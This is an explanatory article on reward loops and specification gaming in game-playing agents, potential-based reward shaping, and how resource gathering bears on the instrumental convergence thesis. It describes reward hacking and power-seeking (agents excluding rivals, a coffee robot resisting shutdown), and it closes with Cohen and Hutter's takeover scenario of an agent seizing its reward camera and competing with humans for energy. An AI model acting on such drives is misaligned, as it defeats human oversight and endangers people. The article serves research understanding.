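# Reward loops and resources gathered as means in game-playing agents

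## What rewards, goals and means are for a game-playing agent

Software agents that learn to play games often learn to collect things, for different reasons. In the racing game CoastRunners, one agent steered its boat in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, because each hit scored points, and never finished the race. In an adventure game, a player leaves a locked door to fetch a key that has no value until it opens the door.

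People have used both kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI systems will tend to gather resources whatever their goals are. This claim is part of a thesis that philosophers and computer scientists call instrumental convergence. Weighing the evidence requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

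### Reward, policy and value

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number given by a rule that the designers fixed beforehand. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. Training changes the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto treat the reward as external to the agent, even when the hardware that computes it is inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

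What counts is the total over the future, not the next payment. In a game that can go on for ever this total may be infinite, so designers usually discount. They pick a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ to the power k. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight. With γ at 0.9 it keeps about 35%. If r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward after two steps and so on, the agent's total is

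γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

(Sutton and Barto give the very next reward its full weight and start discounting from the one after. That divides every total by the same γ, so it never changes which of two courses is better.)

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The final state of a game has a value of zero because no reward comes after it.

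Reward and value can differ, as Sutton and Barto show with a grid of 25 cells. Leaving one special cell, A, gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a cell at the bottom edge. Leaving another, B, gives 5 and sends it to a cell nearer the middle. Bumping into the edge of the grid gives −1, and every other move gives 0. Sutton and Barto compute the value of each cell for an agent that moves at random, with γ at 0.9. No move out of the cell just below A earns a reward, but the cell has a value of 3.0 because it is next to A. A itself has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent lands near an edge that it will probably hit. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward.

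A less abstract example from the same chapter is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging has a reward of 0, and the robot can't pick up cans on the way to the charger. A robot with a low battery may still do well to recharge, because this lowers the risk of needing a rescue, a benefit that the immediate reward for recharging doesn't include.

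An agent can learn that charging or keys are useful without being told. Many learning methods estimate the value of each state. After every move, they shift the estimate for the state the agent just left a little towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state it just entered. Suppose an agent happens to carry a key through a door and finds a prize. The estimate for the spot in front of the door rises. On a later run, the estimate for the spot before that one rises, and after enough runs, so does the estimate for the place where the key lay. This learning can't start until the agent has reached the prize by luck at least once.

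An agent seeks a final goal for its own sake, and a means only because it helps to reach a final goal. For a game-playing agent, the final goal is whatever is rewarded, unless training has produced a different goal. In chess, according to Sutton and Barto, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game. Under that reward, capturing a bishop is a means. If the designers also rewarded captures, capturing would become part of the final goal, and the agent might find a way to take pieces even if doing so lost the game. The same move in the same position can therefore be a means or part of the final goal, depending on the rewards the designers chose.

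### A coin, a key and a finish line

For example, suppose an agent in a toy game stands at a fork. On one side is a coin that gives a reward of 1 and reappears after it is collected. The agent can collect the coin and return to the fork in three steps, and can repeat this forever. On the other side, five steps away, is a finish line that gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. There are no other rewards.

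Circling for the coin brings γ³ + γ⁶ + γ⁹ and so on without end, which adds up to γ³/(1 − γ³). Walking to the finish line brings 10γ⁵. With γ at 0.99 the coin loop is worth about 32.7 and finishing about 9.5, so the best policy never finishes. With γ at 0.9 the coin loop is worth about 2.7 and finishing about 5.9, so the best policy goes straight to the line. (Taking one coin first and finishing afterwards would bring about 5.0.)

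The two versions have the same coin and finish line and differ only in the discount factor γ. Crossing the line gives a reward of 10 once, but the agent then loses every coin it would have collected later, since a finished game has a value of zero. When γ rises past a little over 0.96, the best behaviour changes from crossing the line to circling for coins. An agent that circles forever at 0.99 is therefore playing correctly according to the rewards and discount it was given, even if its designers meant it to finish.

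If a locked door blocks the way to the finish line and the key is in a side room, the agent needs two extra steps to fetch the key and return to the fork. Those steps give a reward of 0, and the whole trip takes seven steps instead of five.

| Course of action from the fork | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle for the coin for ever | 32.7 | 2.7 |
| Walk to the finish line, door open | 9.5 | 5.9 |
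| Fetch the key, then walk to the finish line | 9.3 | 4.8 |

A fair measure of the key's worth is the value of standing at the fork with the key minus the value of standing there without it, with the agent playing as well as possible in both cases. At a γ of 0.9, that is 5.9 minus 4.8, or about 1.1. The reward for picking up the key is still zero, and all of the 1.1 comes from the reward at the finish line.

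If somebody opens the door and leaves it open, the fork is worth 5.9 with or without the key. The key is then worth nothing, and an agent that plays well walks past the side room. The coin gives a reward of 1 whether the door is locked, open or missing, and the hundredth coin gives as much as the first. A second key adds nothing, even when the door is locked.

The key can also become worthless while the door is still shut. At a γ of 0.99, the best policy is to keep circling for the coin instead of going to the finish line, so the fork is worth 32.7 with or without the key. At a γ of 0.9, fetching the key is better than circling if the detour takes no more than seven steps. If it takes eight, the agent does better to collect coins. The key's value therefore depends on what the reward pays for, how heavily the designers discount future rewards, what other rewards are available and how many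 steps it takes to get the key.

All of this concerns the best possible policy, which a trained agent may not reach. An agent that met only locked doors in training might keep fetching keys even when the doors are already open. The arithmetic would then no longer describe what the agent seeks.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The modern idea that very different goals call for the same means goes back partly to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example, described in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books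 and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both. Its goal doesn't rule out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

A later post, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduces the argument to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the system should try to get more resources. Few would dispute the logic, but the second condition can fail. In the toy game, a second key never helps, and even the first doesn't help once the door is open. Omohundro himself allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, for which the drives do not arise, though he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

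The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed in many situations, whichever of "a wide range of final goals" it has, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't normally feel a drive to fill out their tax returns, he notes, although doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims.

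Bostrom argues that agents have reason to gather resources because, with advanced enough technology, matter, space and energy could serve almost any goal. Even a system that had to make only 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit if doing so had no downside, because it could always run one more check that the paperclips were right. But an agent without easy ways of getting or using resources may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort. An eight-step detour for a key is a small example of this. Gathering resources may also not be worthwhile for an agent that competes with others of similar power.

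In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's wording moves from the claim that certain means are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents will seek them, and that the second claim is harder to establish.

Even the claim that gathering resources is useful for most goals is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper in decision theory, examines which choices instrumental rationality would favour in an agent with randomly chosen basic desires. It finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, in line with Bostrom's list, and also towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that leave more options open later. It finds no bias towards the other items on the list, including acquiring resources. An agent with more resources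 will often have more options, so the bias towards keeping options open may favour gathering resources, but the general argument doesn't establish this on its own.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. Their example is staying alive in Atari games, which is a means to different final goals. Avoiding death helps an agent complete the game, and it also helps an agent rewarded for curiosity, roughly for coming across things it can't yet predict.

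The key in the toy game meets the first description, at least when γ is 0.9 and the door is locked. Whether it meets the second depends on what lies behind the door. If the designers moved the reward from the finish line to a gem or a bell in the same room, an agent trained on either reward would still have reason to fetch the key. If they moved the reward to the near side of the door, the key would be useless. A key that fits only one lock is also a poor model of matter and energy, which Bostrom takes to be useful for nearly everything. Wood, gold or territory in a strategy game would be a closer match because a player can use them in many ways, though in most such games those uses all lead to the same victory.

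The boat in CoastRunners keeps circling because it earns a reward on every lap. The player with the key picked it up only to open one door, since the key itself earns no reward. The thesis is about things that agents with widely different final goals would all have reason to gather. Which of these examples, if either, is relevant to it?

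## How an agent comes to repeat a reward instead of finishing the game

The circling boat became known through OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on many games and had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in an internal benchmark for racing games. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people nevertheless take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

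The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

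Clark and Amodei describe one agent in one game, so their post can't show how often this happens. But researchers had already run into the same problem in the 1990s.

### Extra rewards and the circling bicycle

An agent can't start learning until it has reached a reward by luck, so designers often add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for steps in the right direction. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues trace the idea to experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement towards the lever. Shaping is still common in training game-playing agents, including OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2.

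Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards while it approached the goal and losing nothing while it moved away. They explained that such behavior "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

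In another well-known case from those years, designers rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible.

### When circling is the best policy

Repeating a reward is an agent's best strategy only if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to trigger the rewarded event repeatedly. Each full round must yield a positive net reward, after counting any penalties on the way back. And endless rounds must be worth more than finishing, at the discount factor γ that the designers chose.

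The sum for the coin loop in the toy game carries over to any loop. If one round takes n steps and earns a total of G, discounted to the start of the round, circling forever is worth

G/(1 − γⁿ)

When rounds are short and γ is close to 1, the denominator is very small, so even a small gain per round adds up to a large total.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four positions followed by a goal. Each step, in either direction, loses the agent 1 point, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. To draw the agent towards the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points to each of the three forward steps before the last. Each of these steps now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so stepping forward and back earns 1 point per round. Klassen's example has no discounting, so if the agent can go on forever, the rounds eventually add up to more than the 100 points for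 reaching the goal, or any other prize.

As with the coin, enough discounting can remove the problem without changing the rewards. With γ at 0.99 and the first reward counted in full, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and circling about 51. With γ at 0.999, going to the goal is worth about 106 and circling about 501. Changing either of the other two conditions would also remove the problem. If the bonus were 1 instead of 3, a forward step would earn nothing and a step back would still lose 1 point, so circling would lower the agent's total reward. If the agent could collect each bonus only once, it would have no reason to go back.

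A time limit has a similar effect to discounting, because it caps the number of rounds. In Klassen's row, a limit of 20 steps would allow only ten rounds, worth 10 in total, and the agent would do better to finish. A limit of 10,000 steps would allow 5,000 rounds.

These conditions determine which policy is best, but an agent still has to find it. Harutyunyan and colleagues observed this process in a simplified version of the bicycle problem, a grid of 20 by 20 cells with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent earned a reward for reaching the goal, plus a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves usually bring it closer. Moves left or up carried no penalty. An attempt ended when the agent reached the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 training runs of 100 attempts each, agents with the bonus got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because they learned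 they could go back and collect the bonus again.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for moving away from the goal as much as it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form that such a repair has to take. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

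F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that adding it to a game's rewards never changes which policies are best.

The reason is that almost everything cancels. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total shaping reward, with discounting, is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, provided that the end of the game has zero potential, or that the game never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. The agent can't change this remainder, because it depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value from a given state therefore falls by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Klassen points out that this protects nearly optimal policies as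 well as optimal ones, which matters because a trained agent is rarely perfect.

A game with two states, A and B, shows how potential-based shaping differs from an ordinary bonus. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. Each round trip therefore adds up to 0. If the designer instead pays 1 each time the agent enters B, every round trip earns 1, and repeating the loop forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, after discounting.

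| What the agent does | Total from potential-based shaping | Total from a bonus of 1 for entering B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in A and circles forever | 0 | 5.3 |
| Starts in A, goes to B and stays | 0 | 1 |
| Starts in A and stays | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in B and circles forever | −1 | 4.7 |
| Starts in B and stays | −1 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, an agent in A would keep circling even if a finish line worth 5 were one step away, but with potential-based shaping it would step to the finish line.

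The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving to B earns 1 and moving back costs 1. Because the cost comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9. An agent that starts in A therefore gains 0.1 each time it moves to B and back, and it can repeat this forever.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the game. A bonus can still be harmless in a particular game, for example if the agent cannot return to the state where it earned the bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

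Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but it can help the agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping learns in the same way as an agent without it whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The potentials therefore act as a first guess about which states are promising, which the agent can correct from experience. The best guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent.

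Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on their grid by converting the same advice, to move right and down, into potentials that the agents learned during training. These agents learned to reach the goal considerably faster than agents without shaping, even though the same advice had trapped agents in a loop when it was given as a plain bonus.

Potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped with CoastRunners, however. It preserves the best policy for the original reward, which in CoastRunners was the score from hitting targets. If circling in the lagoon was the best way to earn that score, it would have remained the best way under any potential-based shaping. The designers of the bicycle agent added a faulty bonus to a sensible goal, but in CoastRunners the main reward itself was faulty, so OpenAI would have had to replace it.

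### Which progress rewards can't produce a loop

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) address the same question by examining the loops themselves. They train agents that inspect a series of images, record what they find and use it later to answer a question. They divide each task into subgoals and measure progress from 0 to 1, roughly as the share of subgoals for which the agent has valid evidence. The agent can also lose progress, for instance by corrupting a record it needs.

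Suppose a reward depends only on the agent's progress before and after each step. Write F(φ, ψ) for the reward when progress goes from φ to ψ. Chen and colleagues call the reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every series of steps that ends at the level of progress where it began. They prove that a reward is loop-neutral exactly when there is some function h for which

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ)

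One direction is easy. If every reward is a difference of this kind, the terms cancel around a loop, as they did with potentials. For the other direction, assume that every loop adds up to zero and define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. Three loops are then enough:

1. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0 and h(0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) must be −h(x).
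3. Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0. Rearranging gives F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

Chen and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, so their formula has no γ and matches that of Ng and colleagues with γ set to 1. Chen and colleagues ask which progress rewards can't earn an agent anything for going round in a circle, while Ng and colleagues ask which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged in any game.

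Their example of a reward that fails the test pays the agent at every step for its current level of progress. An agent then earns something just by staying where it is. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and lasts 32 steps. An agent that completes the first nine at once and then waits without answering earns 0.9 × 32 = 28.8. An agent that progresses steadily and answers at the last step earns 16.5. (The comparison is between a fast agent that never answers and a slow one that does. An agent that finished everything at once and went on earning until step 32 would get 32.)

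Chen and colleagues also trained agents both ways, using a small vision-language model. On 500 test tasks, agents rewarded for changes in progress completed 25.8% with all the required evidence, compared with 22.6% for agents rewarded at every step for their current progress. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but not large. Agents with no progress reward completed 23.8%, slightly more than those rewarded for current progress. These results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence, since an agent can fail a task for many reasons besides waiting or going round in circles.

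### Rewards written by language models

Some designers now ask a language model to write the shaping rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write rewards for training agents in simple grid worlds. In one world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained without shaping rewards reached the goal in only 2.3% of attempts at the end of training.

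One of the reward functions that Haiku wrote for this world gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. The reward is small, but it adds up over many steps. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so an endless series of forward steps would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99), or 2. A circle would be worth somewhat less because turning earns nothing. Rewarding an action that the agent can repeat endlessly was one of two kinds of mistake that Wang and colleagues found repeatedly when they examined the reward functions. The other was misunderstanding how the game's software worked, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

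Wang and colleagues distinguish between bonuses that an agent can earn once and bonuses that it can earn at every step. They argue from the theory of shaping that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't sustain a loop, because it can't accumulate. A bonus at every step can let a longer attempt earn more reward than a successful one, which gives the agent a reason to put off finishing, as with the circling agent. To make a bonus one-time, the reward function has to track which bonuses it has already given during an attempt, so Wang and colleagues gave the functions a memory.

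Wang and colleagues also note that one-time bonuses aren't entirely safe, because they can still change which route is best. In the toy game with the coin and the key, with γ at 0.9 and the door open, the agent should walk straight to the finish line. A one-time bonus of 2 for picking up the key would make it worth fetching the key first, even though the agent doesn't need it. The agent would still finish the game, but two steps later than necessary.

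Better instructions made these mistakes much less damaging. Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the game's software and warned them about rewards that accumulate. On DoorKey-8×8, agents then reached the goal in 79.2% of attempts with Haiku's first reward functions, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5's and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. So the circling agent shows what can go wrong when a model writes rewards from a basic prompt, but it is a poor guide to what stronger models do with a good prompt.

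### What a loop shows

High reward and a low success rate don't always mean that an agent is stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues used an automatic check that raised a warning when an agent earned a lot of reward but reached the goal in fewer than 20% of attempts. The boat in CoastRunners fits that description, but so can an agent that is still learning and hasn't yet put the steps together. In a small test on another grid world, with three training runs for each version, agents reached the goal 71% of the time with the check on and 100% with it off. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms led the language model to rewrite reward functions that were working.

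In some games, an agent can repeat a reward and still do what the game requires. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an extra reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole leaned. An agent can collect that reward repeatedly by letting the pole lean a little one way and then the other. This did much less harm than the loop on the grid, because the aim was to keep the pole up for as long as possible, and an agent keeps it up by repeatedly correcting the lean. The bonus still distorted the task slightly, since an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus.

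Agents can exploit a faulty reward without repeating anything. DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 cases in which AI systems found ways to earn reward without doing what their designers intended. In one, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. As in CoastRunners, the cause was a faulty reward, but the robot had no reason to flip the block again.

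Clark and Amodei drew a similar lesson from the boat. It is often hard to specify exactly what an agent should do, so designers reward something easier to measure and hope this produces the behaviour they want. The boat's designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points, and it found an excellent way to score them. Clark and Amodei suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's behaviour, or working out a more sensible reward from many similar games. These remedies change what the agent learns from. They don't require it to be less effective at earning reward, because the boat's learning had worked as intended.

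## The case for counting only resources gathered as means

The boat in CoastRunners went round in circles because training makes an agent better at earning reward, and circling earned more than finishing the race. This explanation doesn't depend on the instrumental convergence thesis. People who accept the thesis and people who reject it would have expected the same behaviour if they had known how the game scored points. Many therefore hold that a reward loop is not evidence for the thesis, and that only resources gathered as means can count as evidence for it.

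The argument relies on the rule that an observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Wet grass in the morning is usually a good sign of rain, but it is no evidence of rain in a garden where a sprinkler runs every night, because the grass would be wet anyway.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, where odds of 2 to 1 for a claim correspond to a probability of 2/3:

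odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose someone starts by giving the thesis a probability of 0.5. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

If repeating a rewarded event is the best policy, a well-trained agent will probably find it, whether or not agents with other goals would seek the same means. If the probability is, say, 0.9 either way, the ratio is 1, and seeing the loop leaves a belief of 0.5 in the thesis unchanged. The same would be true if both probabilities were 0.01. The boat surprised Clark and Amodei because they had been wrong about how the score related to finishing the race, which has no bearing on the thesis.

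Suppose an agent is rewarded only for winning, and it gathers wood, which brings no reward itself but makes a win more likely. Suppose also that the probability of this behavior is 0.8 if the thesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. Observing it then moves the odds on the thesis from even to 2 to 1, so belief in the thesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

If nobody can win the game without wood, the same observation is much weaker evidence, because any agent that has learned to win must have learned to gather wood, whatever is true of agents in general. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, the belief moves only to about 0.52.

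| What the observer watches for | Probability if the thesis is true | Probability if it is false | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward loop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gathering an unpaid resource that helps | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gathering an unpaid resource that a win requires | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The last column shows how strongly the absence of each behavior would count against the thesis. An agent ignoring useful wood would count heavily against it, but an agent failing to find a reward loop wouldn't count against it at all. About eleven independent observations of necessary resources would move the odds as far as one observation of a resource that is useful but optional.

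A reward loop can still be good evidence for other claims, such as that designers often reward something other than what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe most published examples of this problem as benign and say that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They also argue that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Even if these claims are true, the boat's behavior is not evidence about whether agents with different goals seek the same means.

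### Telling a means from a reward

A case of gathering has to meet three conditions before it counts as acquisition as a means:

1. The item paid no reward in training.
2. Holding the item helps the agent to win, or to earn whatever else its reward pays for.
3. The agent gathers the item for that reason.

A single formula covers the first two. Suppose that picking up an item takes one step and changes nothing else. Compared with letting the step pass, picking it up is worth

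r + γ × (value with the item − value without it)

where r is the reward for the pickup itself. People who count only means leave r aside and look at the second term. For the key in the toy game, with γ at 0.9 and the door locked, r is 0 and the difference in value at the fork is about 1.1. For the coin, r is 1 and the difference is zero, because a coin that the agent has already collected does nothing for it later.

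Some items are both rewarded and useful as means. Minerals in the strategy game StarCraft II can be, depending on the reward researchers train the agent with. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper that proposed the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, describes the full game as rewarding only a win, a loss or a tie, so minerals there are purely a means. But the paper also introduced several small training tasks, one of which rewards the agent for the total minerals and gas it collects in a limited time. To do well, the agent has to build more workers and expand its base. Building workers uses minerals, so a mineral in this task earns a reward and also helps the agent collect more. A spectator watching an agent mine couldn't tell which task it had trained on.

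*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) treats whether an agent gathers something "for that reason" as a question about what the agent would do if things were different, rather than about its mind. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act as it does if the outcome were certain anyway. Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow, since she would stop if they were sure to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

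This definition of intention covers means as well as final goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off. If any of these steps were certain to happen without the robot's help, it could skip that step. The robot therefore intends every step, although it wants only the coffee for its own sake.

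An experimenter could test why the agent collects the key by giving it one at the start. If the agent no longer visits the side room, it had been going there for the key. But an agent whose goal was simply to have one key would also stop going. The experimenter should therefore run a separate trial in which the door is already open and the agent isn't given a key. The agent would still fetch the key if having it was the goal, but not if it only needed the key to open the door.

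An item like the mineral needs more care because an agent may have several reasons for gathering it. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and who would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. They handle such cases by guaranteeing several outcomes at once. An agent that mines for both the reward and the workers might keep mining if it were guaranteed the workers, and stop only if it were guaranteed the reward as well.

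Ward and colleagues apply their test to CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin therefore did not fully explain why it ran there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it was trying to get the coin.

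Ward and colleagues prove that the test reveals an agent's intentions if the agent finds a best policy however the game changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but few trained agents meet these conditions. An agent that has never started a game with a key in hand might avoid the side room only because the situation is unfamiliar. Ward and colleagues met a similar problem with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, but other explanations are more likely.

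### Agents that loop and also acquire means

An agent in a reward loop may have good reason to acquire things that earn no reward, which is a problem for people who set reward loops aside. In an online discussion of instrumental convergence, one participant guessed that two StarCraft agents, rewarded every time they gathered resources, would with enough training start fighting each other for control of the map. Territory in such a game would be a means of getting minerals, which would be part of the agents' final goal.

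The StarCraft II task that rewards collecting minerals and gas tests one part of this guess, whether agents expand. The agents in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scored highly on all seven of the game's small training tasks, so they had probably learned to build workers, though their scores don't show how they played. And if no agent can score well without more workers, this evidence is closer to the case that moved belief to 0.52 than to the one that moved it to 0.67.

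Two simpler games come closer to a fight over territory. In Gathering, two agents collect apples for reward and can fire a beam that removes the other agent from the game for a while (DeepMind, 2017). Firing the beam earns no reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that agents learned to be highly aggressive where apples were scarce and less aggressive where they were plentiful. In the version used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent has to hit its rival twice to remove it for 25 steps. Attacking takes time that the agent could spend collecting apples, but it can have the apples to itself while its rival is gone.

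*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a game that also gives agents a reason to defend territory. Apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. The chance is 1% with one or two nearby and zero with none, so an area that agents have stripped stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Agents can again use a beam to remove others for 25 steps. Firing the beam or being hit by it brings no reward or penalty.

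At first apples were plentiful, and the agents soon learned not to fire. After about 900 games they had become so good at collecting that they stripped the map early in each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Harvests began to recover from about the 1,500th game, as the agents started firing at each other. Initially they fired only when apples were very scarce, but later they fired when there were more. Because some agents were always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back.

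Perolat and colleagues then ran an experiment with twelve agents in which only one could fire. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and to harvest there without using up the apples. It moved less than the other eleven and collected more. In another experiment, all the agents could fire, and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each. The first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time.

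These agents did roughly what the StarCraft guess describes, and their territory largely meets the three conditions. The agents got no reward for holding territory itself, but an agent that held it collected more apples. Perolat and colleagues also estimated that, late in training, agents that fired did better than agents that didn't, regardless of how many others fired.

The evidence about why the agents fired is less direct. They stopped firing when apples were plentiful and started when apples were scarce, as expected if they fired to get apples. But this compares the agents at different stages of training. A better test would be to take an agent that had learned to guard its territory, fill the whole map with apples, and see whether it stopped guarding.

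The agents were rewarded for collecting apples, so their doing so is no evidence for the thesis. But they also kept others away from the apples, which is some evidence, so the game is still relevant even though it rewards apples.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne take the objection much further in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of the source of its reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published by The Conversation. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 rating how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

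The number on the box and the number in front of the camera have always matched, so the agent can't know which determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number in front of the camera. To keep a 1 there for ever, it has to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans. More energy can always make the camera a little safer, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

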